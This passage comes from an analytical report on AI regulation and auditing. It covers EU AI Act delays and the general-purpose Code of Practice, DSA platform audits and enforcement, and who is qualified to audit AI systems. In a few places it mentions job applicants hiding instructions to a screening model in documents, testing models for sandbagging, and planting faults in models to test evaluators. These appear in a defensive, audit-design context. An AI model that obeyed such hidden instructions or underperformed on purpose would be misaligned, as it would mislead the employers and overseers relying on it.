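The Commission had proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support, but Parliament and the member states settled on fixed dates. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan for, and slow drafting of the standards cannot alone delay the law further. But the same problem will return if the standards are still missing in late 2027.

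The postponement makes people who apply for jobs and loans wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection because of a delay in the standards that they did not cause. The argument for it is that every provider would otherwise have had to work out alone what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means, and small companies would have struggled most. But the Act never required anyone to use a standard.

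The exemption for older systems could delay compliance much further. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years. Companies therefore have an incentive to launch before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply by a fixed date, 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

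To reduce duplication, the regulation also requires the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and the safety law for their product. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify when a product law that protects people equally well can replace parts of the Act. By August 2028, it must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

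Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. The Act treats a model as having "systemic risk" if it is among the most capable and could cause harm on a large scale. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate such models, including through adversarial testing, but does not require them to use an outside evaluator.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risks, as well as testing it themselves. These evaluators must know the risk in question, have experience testing models and have adequate information security. After release, developers also give some outside evaluators free access and promise not to retaliate against those who follow set conditions.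 This is similar to the safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

The code lets a developer do without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe, with respect to the risk concerned, as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

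Both exceptions have a practical justification. Testing a slightly smaller version of an assessed model from scratch would waste scarce expertise, and for some risks there may be very few evaluators. But the developer makes the first judgement about whether its new model is as safe as the old one, and an outsider might usefully check that judgement. A developer is also more likely to find no evaluators if it offers them little time, money or access.

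The code also relies on internal checks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance about that management. Unlike an outside evaluator, who tests the model, the people responsible for assurance can look at how the company makes its decisions.

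Until a harmonised standard exists, a developer may use the code to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Following the code is useful evidence, but it gives no presumption of conformity, so the authorities do not have to start by presuming that the developer has met its obligations. Article 40 reserves that presumption for standards that have gone through the European standards bodies and been published in the Official Journal, and the code has not been through either step.

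In the 2026 regulation, the European Union removed the Commission's power to give the code formal legal approval, arguing that a document with such limited effect did not need it. According to the European Commission, the standards in preparation deal specifically with high-risk systems. No existing standard therefore gives frontier developers the presumption of conformity, and none of the current drafts will.

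### Who should make judgements about fundamental rights

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards that help minimise risks to safety and fundamental rights. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* points out that they must therefore make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The limit on wrongful rejections in the nursing example was such a choice. If a harmonised standard set the limit at 2%, a nurse who challenged a tool with a rate of 1.9% would have to argue against a presumption that the tool conforms to the Act, based on a limit chosen by a private committee.

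Corporate Europe Observatory took this argument to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes made public, and consultants required to name their clients, under rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. It relied on the 2024 judgment on access to standards and on *James Elliott Construction* (2016), in which the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. The group argued that standards should therefore be made as openly as legislation.

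The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the judgments do not apply to drafts and minutes. It added that releasing those would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. It also objected that the ban on conflicts of interest in its expert groups would, if applied to JTC 21, exclude companies that make AI systems, along with their expertise. That is a good reason not to copy the rule on conflicts, but it does not apply to the rules on openness.

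The Commission responded to the charge of industry dominance by citing a March 2025 questionnaire, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is some evidence against the charge, though it measures attendance better than influence. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot easily check who counts as independent.

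Groups without a commercial stake in AI have some influence. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the committee's work on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. A body representing small businesses chairs the group responsible for the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000 for their work on all standards, not only those on AI. The Commission acknowledges that these groups still find the length of the process and the cost of taking part difficult.

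CEN and CENELEC sent their own reply, which the Commission attached. Under their rules, working documents should not leave the organisations involved, but anyone interested can comment on a finished draft through a national body. CEN and CENELEC said they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, with a website and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. Public comment is a real opportunity to object, but it comes late, and people who see only the finished draft cannot tell which alternatives the committee rejected or who opposed them.

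In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission that important questions remained. She wanted to know what legal means the Commission had to make the standards bodies more open. The Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the Court has not ruled on whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

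The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that the decision, issued on 25 November, found no maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it meaningfully reviews their standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparency and made several non-binding suggestions.

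This clears the Commission of failing in its duties but leaves open whether a private committee should make such choices. The Commission says it checks that a standard complies with the law and may not otherwise interfere with the technical content. It could reject a standard that ignored discrimination, but if the law requires only "appropriate" accuracy, the Commission would have less basis for choosing between limits of 1% and 2% on wrongful rejections.

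EN 18286 hardly tested this, because it deals mainly with procedures. The drafts on risk management and accuracy are more likely to involve such choices. If they handle fundamental rights badly, the Commission can refuse to cite them and write common specifications under Article 41, which would leave the decision with a public institution.

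## The yearly audits of large online platforms in the EU

Under the AI Act, most companies assess their own high-risk systems. The EU is stricter with the largest online platforms and search engines, which must pay for an outside audit at least once a year under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Many of the duties the auditor checks concern AI, because these companies use it to recommend posts, place advertisements and find illegal content.

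The European Commission designates a service as "very large" if at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use it every month. The list includes Chinese and European companies as well as American ones (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, as a search engine, along with the platforms Reddit and Roblox. The first audited period starts four months after designation, and the auditor has a year from then to complete the report, so ChatGPT's first audit report may not be ready until December 2027.

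### What the auditor checks and may demand

Article 37 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the auditor to check all the duties in the law's third chapter, plus any commitments the company has made under the DSA's codes of conduct and crisis protocols. Some duties are simple, such as giving users a contact point. Article 27 requires a platform to explain in plain language the main factors its recommender system uses to choose what people see. Article 38 requires the platform to offer a version of that system that does not rely on profiling users. The broadest duties, in Articles 34 and 35, are to assess the "systemic risks" of the service, such as harm to elections, public health or children, and to take measures to reduce them.

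The auditor must be independent, and the company has to give it all relevant data, let it into the company's premises and answer its questions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out the detailed audit rules, adds access to staff, subcontractors, algorithmic systems and the environments where the company tests them. On paper, auditors get far more than black-box access.

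### The Commission's audit rules

Auditors must reach each conclusion with reasonable assurance, which the European Commission defines as high but not absolute. They start by estimating the "audit risk", the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, which has three parts. Inherent risk depends on how easily this kind of service could breach the duty being audited. Control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks miss an error in what it tells the auditor, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too.

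Financial auditors often multiply inherent risk, control risk and detection risk to get a rough estimate of audit risk. Suppose an auditor puts the inherent risk at 50% and the control risk at 40%, and wants an audit risk of 5%. The detection risk can then be at most 25%, because 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the platform had no working checks, the control risk would be 100% and the detection risk could be at most 10%, so the auditor would have to test much more.

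Auditors can examine the platform's internal controls or test the results directly, which is called substantive testing. For algorithmic systems, the Commission also wants tests such as repeating the platform's accuracy measurements, running the system in a simulated environment, collecting data from the live service, or trying to make the system fail. For example, to check a feed that is supposed to work without profiling, an auditor could set up accounts with very different viewing histories, switch each to that feed and see whether the recommendations still reflect those histories. If the platform personalises its service, the auditor should sample different groups of users.

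For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The middle grade still means the platform complies. The Commission tells auditors to base their criteria on benchmarks the platform supplies, and to use "positive with comments" when the platform meets a benchmark but the auditor has remarks about that benchmark. Suppose a platform aims to answer reports of illegal content within ten days, and does. An auditor who accepts that benchmark but thinks seven days would be better can say so only in a comment.

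If the overall opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to write an "implementation report" that explains how it will carry out those measures or justifies doing something else. It must publish the audit report within three months of the audit's completion, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

### Two audits of X

In 2024, the social media platform X received one of the most critical reports of the first round of audits. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) examines what became of the report.

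The criterion came from Article 34(2), which requires a platform to consider how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affect systemic risks. The auditor, FTI Consulting, looked for these analyses in X's risk assessment and found basic gaps. X told FTI that it had assessed the risks of its data use separately, but did not provide the document.

FTI also examined X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI expected X to also consider whether leaving the posts up could increase it.

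FTI reached negative conclusions on Article 34(2) and on Article 35(1), the duty to reduce risks. It reached no conclusion on whether X had kept the supporting documents, because it could not verify that they existed. These findings are about missing analysis and paperwork. Measuring how much X's recommender system spread harmful posts would have required experiments or a study of data on what users saw.

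X refused to carry out the recommendations. In its implementation report, it argued that the Commission was already investigating the same duties, that their meaning was uncertain, and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. Albert considers this a weak excuse, and it looks weak for at least one of the gaps, because X could have produced its assessment of data risks without waiting for anyone to interpret the law.

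X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. BDO's *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025) contains no conclusion on the duties the Commission was investigating.

### The first two rounds of results

Three accounting firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. According to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. For the other two audits, X used FTI and Wikipedia used Holistic AI, which also audits hiring tools in New York. Only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second round.

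Eighteen of the nineteen platforms received negative reports in the first round, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers all 23 reports published in late 2025. Nineteen services received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission had so many open investigations.

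One failed duty is generally enough to make the overall opinion negative, so a negative opinion sounds worse than it is. If a platform had 50 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would pass them all only about one time in twenty. Some failures are also partial or already fixed. The audit report on Google Play, published by Google (2025), includes the grade "negative – except for", which can cover a problem that the company fixed during the audited year.

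The conclusions on individual duties are therefore more informative. These are some of KPMG's figures for the second round, which may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly tell people who report illegal content the decision and how to contest it (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Publish figures on content moderation (Article 15(1)) | 43% | 30% | 22% | 4% |
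| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Explain the recommender system (Article 27(1)) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer recommendations without profiling (Article 38) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |

The most common defects were late or incomplete notices to users. Auditors also found platforms that handled complaints slowly, gave no priority to reports from approved "trusted flaggers", or failed to suspend people who repeatedly posted illegal content. These duties are relatively easy to test because an auditor can sample complaints and check the dates.

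No platform failed a duty on recommender systems, although 13% to 25% of the conclusions on these duties had been negative the year before. But many platforms still said too little about how much weight their systems give each factor. The weights matter because one factor can count for far more than the others, as emoji reactions once did on Facebook.

Across all duties, KPMG reports that the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, while the negative share fell from 11% to 6%. Some of this may be real progress, but the percentages exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, so an auditor who declines to judge a failing duty raises the positive share. This happened with X's risk assessment, which the auditor declined to judge even though X had refused to make the changes FTI recommended. The second round also included four services that were not in the first.

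Differences between auditors make comparisons harder still. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors of eight platforms popular with influencers checked Article 26(2), which requires platforms to let users declare that a post is advertising. The auditors interpreted the duty differently, and some tested it more rigorously than others, but all of them found that the platform they audited complied.

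### Why auditors lacked benchmarks

Auditors can check whether a platform met a deadline, but Article 34 does not say how thoroughly a platform must study its effect on elections, and Article 35 does not say how much risk may remain. In the first round, auditors mostly dealt with this by checking procedures. They asked whether the platform had a documented process, had linked each risk to a measure, and had paperwork that matched the law.

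A platform must also assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. An auditor would have had to decide what counts as critical to find that a platform had missed such an assessment. Albert found that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search instead recommended clearer internal policies on when to assess risks, which would still let the platforms set the criteria that their auditors later applied.

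The auditors have a reasonable defence, because the duties were new and the Commission itself had told them to start from the platforms' benchmarks. Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes* reports that platforms interpreted terms differently, which led to significant variation. KPMG attributes the many comments on Articles 34 and 35 to the articles' broad and subjective wording, and says more guidance is needed. An auditor who invented a strict threshold could face a dispute with the client and later find that the Commission disagreed.

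The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting children give auditors a public benchmark. Under the guidelines, it is not enough for a platform to ask users their age, so an auditor can cite them when a site relies on that question alone. They are not binding, but KPMG expects them to become the main benchmark for this duty.

The auditors' practice of withholding conclusions is harder to defend. The European Contact Group, an industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors in many cases not to judge compliance with a duty that the Commission is investigating. In the first round, auditors therefore gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok complied with Articles 34 and 35. The group says the Commission may have important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also worry about liability if the Commission later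 contradicts them.

Article 37 lets an auditor explain why it could not reach an opinion, but FTI's report on X shows that an auditor can reach one while an investigation is open. The legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts that these disclaimers have a legal basis, and when Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the question. An auditor could reach a conclusion on the available evidence and warn that the Commission might have more. That would be more useful to readers than no opinion, and the Commission would still be free to disagree.

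### Comparing the audits with the Commission's findings

The Commission's decisions provide an outside check on the auditors. By July 2026, it had issued three fines under the DSA (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). The table compares these fines, and a preliminary finding against Meta, with what auditors had said.

| Company | Commission's action | Subject | What auditors had said |
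|---|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Transparency, including its public archive of advertisements | BDO gave no conclusion on duties under investigation; FTI had given negative conclusions on some of them |
| Temu | €200 million fine, May 2026 | Its 2024 risk assessment | No audit report published as of December 2025 |
| AliExpress | €550 million fine, July 2026 | Assessing and reducing the risk of illegal products | KPMG gave no opinion on these duties in the first round |
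| Meta | Preliminary finding, December 2026 | Assessing and reducing the risk of scam advertisements | EY gave no opinion on Articles 34 and 35 in the first round |

The comparison is of little use for judging whether auditors' conclusions are accurate, because most auditors avoided the duties that the Commission was investigating. It does show that the audits often lacked conclusions in the areas where the Commission later found the most serious problems. FTI's negative conclusions on X's risk assessment are the best candidate for a test of accuracy, but in December 2025 the Commission was still investigating those duties.

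The Temu case also shows that the audits tend to lack evidence from direct testing. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about online shopping and had seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal goods. An independent testing organisation bought products from the site for the Commission. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that could suffocate a child. An auditor who only checked that Temu had identified illegal products as a risk might well have passed the assessment, but buying and testing some chargers would have given the auditor a reason to fail it.

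In the AliExpress case, the Commission looked at staffing levels, how well detection systems worked and whether the company acted against offending traders. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) concludes that platforms need strong evidence and meaningful metrics to defend their risk assessments. AliExpress has reportedly said it will appeal, and argues that the fine ignores its improvements.

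*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) states that the risk of scam advertisements stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can still contest this before the Commission makes a final decision. An auditor who compares each year's assessment with the previous one is well placed to notice such a pattern, and could ask why the measures were not working.

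Enforcement may also give later auditors better criteria. In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct its risk assessment. Temu promised to analyze its own platform, use "reliable metrics" for whether its measures work, and study whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). An auditor could check all of these and use the Commission's decision as a guide to what is inadequate.

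### Researchers as a second check

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers, whom the platforms neither choose nor pay, access to platform data. They can study information that is already public on a service, and "vetted" researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks. A national regulator vets them, for example the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán in Ireland, according to legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement*.

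The detailed rules on vetted access came into force on 29 October 2025. They require platforms to describe the data they hold, so that researchers know what they can request, and to provide secure environments for sensitive data. The second round of audits covered an earlier period, in which KPMG says platforms received no requests for vetted access. Auditors could therefore check only whether platforms had procedures ready. For about half the services, they marked most of Article 40 as not applicable.

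A researcher can investigate effects that a procedural audit misses. Suppose a marketplace gives a researcher records of every product it recommended in a month and every listing it later removed as illegal. If illegal products made up 1% of all listings but 3% of recommendations, the recommender system was showing them three times as often as a random selection would. The researcher would then have to find out why, perhaps by checking whether illegal products were cheaper and more popular.

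Researchers cannot replace auditors, because they choose their own questions and nobody has to check the duties they leave out. They also depend on the platform to supply complete data. An auditor with access to the platform's systems could compare the files the platform gave researchers with the original records and catch a problem that neither the researchers nor the public could see.

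## Who is qualified to audit

Accounting firms carried out most of the first audits under the Digital Services Act, although many of the duties they checked concerned recommender systems and other AI. Accountants know how to check whether a company answered complaints on time, but an AI audit may also require working out why a recommender system favours angry posts, which takes different training.

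### The skills an audit needs

In the earlier example of a tool that screens nurses' applications, the lack of a single skill could make the audit unreliable. An auditor who knows little statistics might test 50 qualified nurses trained abroad, find no wrongful rejections and pass the tool. The true rate of wrongful rejections could still be almost 6%, three times the hospital chain's limit. A machine-learning engineer would also ask whether the vendor had trained the model on the applications used in the test, which would make the tool look better than it is.

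Someone who has recruited nurses will know which countries' certificates look unusual and should be in the sample. A security specialist would check whether applicants can get themselves accepted by hiding instructions to the model in a document. The team also needs a lawyer to say which groups discrimination law protects, and someone trained in audit method to make sure the vendor has handed over all the applications, including any that make its product look bad.

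Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Subjects such as biological weapons require additional specialists.

Few organisations have all these people, because they come from separate professions. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. In her view, neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, but lawyers who advise the companies being audited raise similar concerns. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and that safety researchers may lack audit experience or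 sufficient independence. Many of the people who know frontier models best own shares in the companies that build them, so they may not be independent.

Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to work in teams drawn from several organisations. A large accounting firm could examine records and interview staff, and pay a specialist evaluator to test the models. One lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit. Otherwise, each firm may assume that another has covered a gap. For example, a security firm might check whether thieves could copy the model's weights, while nobody checks whether an attacker could corrupt the training data. A respectable firm could also be the lead auditor in name only, while a subcontractor does all the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest having lead auditors sign their findings, which they say has improved results in financial auditing.

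### What each kind of auditor can conclude

The table gives the typical strengths of six kinds of auditor. Individual organisations differ, and some fit more than one row.

| Auditor | Usual strength | Can credibly conclude | Needs help to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Records, sampling, formal opinions | A platform told users its decisions promptly throughout the year | Its recommender system does not spread harmful posts |
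| Certification bodies | Management systems | A company manages its AI as ISO/IEC 42001 requires | A particular model is accurate |
| Specialist evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Tests of frontier models | A model completed a dangerous task under stated conditions | The developer follows its safety policy across the company |
| Government institutes, such as AISI | Tests of frontier models, especially for security risks | One developer's model attacked outsiders more often than another's in the same simulation | A developer's internal controls work |
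| Academics | New methods, published in full | A product makes more errors for one group of people | The product has no other serious faults |
| Civil-society groups | Knowledge of the people affected | Employers' published audits lack information the law requires | Why a tool disadvantages a group |

Academics and civil-society groups rarely get inside access, but they have caught problems that paid auditors missed or caused. For example, researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities found impossible ratios in more than half of New York's bias audits.

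Technical skill doesn't guarantee a well-run test. AISI has some of the most experienced model testers anywhere, yet it gave faulty instructions in its July 2026 test of Mythos 5 and had no monitoring designed to follow the test in real time. Someone with a background in audit or laboratory practice might have asked about both beforehand. All testers are also limited in what they can claim. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

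### How auditors get recognised

Customers can't easily judge an auditor's skill, so they rely on a chain of bodies that vouch for one another. An individual auditor can obtain a certificate, and ISO/IEC 17024 sets the requirements for the organisations that certify people (ANAB, 2026). The auditor's employer can obtain accreditation from a national body, such as ANAB in the United States or the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which assesses the firm's competence.

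Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and assessors from other countries' accreditation bodies visit to check that they follow it. If a body passes, its counterparts abroad agree to treat its accreditations as equivalent to their own. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation long ran such an arrangement for laboratories and inspectors. The organization is now Global ACI (Global Accreditation Cooperation), according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*.

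The standard the firm must meet depends on its work. A firm that issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers bodies that certify management systems. A firm that certifies products, processes or services must meet ISO/IEC 17065 instead. Such a firm could certify that the nursing tool wrongly rejects no more than 2% of qualified applicants in each group, but only if a certification scheme already included that limit.

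ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for laboratories, comes closest to fitting the work of specialist evaluators. It requires a laboratory to show that its methods are valid, estimate the uncertainty of its measurements and monitor its results, where possible by comparing them with those of other laboratories. Accreditation covers only the kinds of test named in its scope. Accreditation would suit a stable measurement, such as the error rate of a face recognition product, but is harder to apply to a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because evaluators have to keep changing the test as models improve.

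Evaluators could still use the comparisons between laboratories. Several firms could receive the same model with a planted fault, as in the experiments described earlier, and an accreditation body could check which of them found it. Some of the models should have no planted fault, to catch firms that report faults everywhere.

Most checks in the current chain of accreditation and certification are checks on procedures. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is the form India's accreditation board uses when a firm applies to certify AI management systems. For each requirement, the firm names the procedure that covers it, and the board's assessors mark "yes" or "no". The board thus checks that the firm has a procedure for choosing competent auditors, who will check that a company has procedures for managing AI. Both the firm and the company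 could pass these checks without anybody testing a model. The process does include some direct observation, since ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a competent evaluator to watch a new auditor conduct an audit before the firm relies on that person.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes the certification of AI management systems as a new market that needs specific competence criteria. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, supplies them. It supplements 17021-1 for firms that certify companies under 42001. According to the text in NABCB's form, each auditor must have:

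- education or professional training equivalent to a university degree
- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, plus a year or more of work involving AI
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems, within the past five years

Someone who has worked for four years in data protection and one year on an AI project could therefore qualify after a three-day course and some supervised audits, without ever having trained or tested a model.

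The team as a whole must also understand machine learning, data quality, bias and the laws that apply to AI. It must be able to trace an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed. One member's knowledge of the technical activity under audit can make up for a colleague's lack of it. These requirements seem sensible for checking how a company manages its AI. But apart from the observed audits, they are mostly about years, hours and previous jobs, which are only indirect evidence that an auditor will notice a problem.

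A team leader must also have taken part in at least three management-system audits from start to finish, supervised by someone who has conducted at least three audits under 42001. The first team leaders could not meet this requirement, so the standard lets leaders count information security audits instead for up to two years after 2025. When that exception ends, the supervision rule could slow the profession's growth. A supervisor who conducts ten audits a year with one trainee at each could train about three new leaders a year.

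ISO/IEC 42006 also bars certification firms from outsourcing any of this work. A firm may hire an individual specialist on contract, but it can't pay a company such as Apollo Research to do part of a 42001 audit. The ban makes clear who is responsible for the result, but it also means these audits can't use the teams of several firms that Brundage and colleagues recommend for frontier developers.

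If a client wants to withhold source code or raw data, the certification firm must decide whether it can do an adequate audit without them. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. The certificate must state that it does not entitle the company to label its products as certified. ISO (2025) adds that 42006 can form part of a wider scheme for certifying AI products under ISO/IEC 17065, but that scheme would have to supply the product requirements.

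### What the law demands of an auditor

Laws that require audits differ greatly in how much they ask of the auditor, and in whether anyone checks beforehand.

| Law | What the auditor needs | Who checks beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Impartial judgement, and no disqualifying ties to the employer, the vendor or the tool | No public body |
| EU Digital Services Act | Independence, proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, and professional ethics | The platform that hires the auditor |
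| EU AI Act, for notified bodies | Independence, and enough permanently available technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant kinds of AI | A national authority |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, for audits from 2028 | Financial independence and "demonstrated competence" | The developer that hires the auditor |

New York City does not test the competence of bias auditors, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not approve auditors or keep a list of approved ones. The city's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a set of slides for audit firms, covers independence, data and calculations but lists no qualifications. Anyone with no ties to the employer or vendor could apparently do a bias audit, whatever their qualifications.

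The low standard for auditors matters even though the required calculation is simple division. Some auditors based their results on randomly generated scores, which someone who understood the purpose of the audit would be unlikely to do. The city could cheaply catch the worst misunderstandings by asking each auditor to analyse a practice dataset with known answers.

The DSA formally requires auditors to have substantial expertise, but not a licence, an examination or accreditation. The platform decides whether a firm is competent before hiring it. Firms that all count as qualified may still test the same duty with quite different rigour, as the audits of influencer platforms showed.

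The AI Act is the strictest of the four because an authority must examine a notified body before that body can assess anything, apart from the temporary exception for existing product assessors. A body can support its application with an accreditation certificate or, if it has none, with other evidence. Because the Act relies mostly on self-assessment, notified bodies assess few AI systems.

In Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins, demonstrated competence includes experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. A firm without such experts on its staff could hire them from outside, which makes sense when there are so few. But the wording also seems to admit a firm whose only experience is a week-long contract with one expert. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the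 statute describes "a profession that does not exist". That is fair about people who combine the required skills, but too harsh about the skills themselves, which do exist separately.

Voluntary commitments can be even vaguer. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six US companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Desai points out that their accord with the White House does not define who qualifies.

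### Personal credentials

Individuals can now earn several certificates in AI auditing. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit credential in 2025 for people who already hold an established audit qualification. The multiple-choice exam covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. A pass is good evidence that an experienced auditor knows the vocabulary and which questions to ask about a model's data, testing and monitoring. It is much weaker evidence that the auditor could design a test for sandbagging or notice that the company's own test measures the wrong thing.

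Other credentials are tied to ISO/IEC 42001. The company PECB (2026) announced that in August 2026 it became the first body accredited by UKAS to certify people for implementing and auditing AI systems. The schemes cover "lead implementers" and "lead auditors" under 42001, so they concern managing AI rather than testing AI systems. TRECCERT, a competitor, has accreditation from ANAB for similar certificates.

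This kind of accreditation means that an independent body has examined how the company sets and marks its exams, which is useful to an employer comparing certificates. PECB is accredited under the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024. A new edition appeared in March 2026, and IAS (2026), another accreditation body, says that Global ACI has set a 36-month transition. The rules for certifying auditors may therefore change again before many people hold these certificates.

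None of the 42001 or ISACA credentials would qualify someone to lead an audit of a frontier developer alone. They seem best suited to experienced auditors who will work with technical specialists.

### How many auditors there are

AI auditors are hard to count because there is no agreed definition of one. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) that 524 companies in the country sold AI assurance, of which 84 specialised in it. The department's count included consultants and sellers of testing software, so the number of firms that could independently audit a complicated system must be much smaller.

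Brundage and colleagues describe the pool of technical experts for frontier AI as small but do not estimate its size. They want companies, charities, investors and insurers to fund regular public reports on the quantity and quality of audit capacity. One measure they propose is whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Lawmakers need such figures before they set deadlines, because requiring more audits than competent auditors can carry out encourages auditors to cut corners.

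Fear of lawsuits could further reduce the supply of auditors. An auditor is usually far smaller than the developer it audits, and a negative report could lower the developer's share price. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors might sensibly turn down the riskiest systems, which most need independent checks. They recommend safe harbours partly to prevent this.

### Tiered accreditation and the case against early licensing

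Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors. A basic tier would establish that an auditor understands AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialties such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Organisations could gain accreditation based on their accredited staff and their quality management. People without accreditation could still do limited jobs, such as technical analysis, under an accredited auditor.

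The programme would also train academics, including graduate students, many of whom have the technical skills but have never done an audit. Brundage and colleagues doubt that the profession can grow fast enough without them.

One proposal is a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US public companies. The nonprofit would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from firms that do bad work. An inspector could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This would be expensive, but unlike an exam or an experience requirement, it would test what auditors find.

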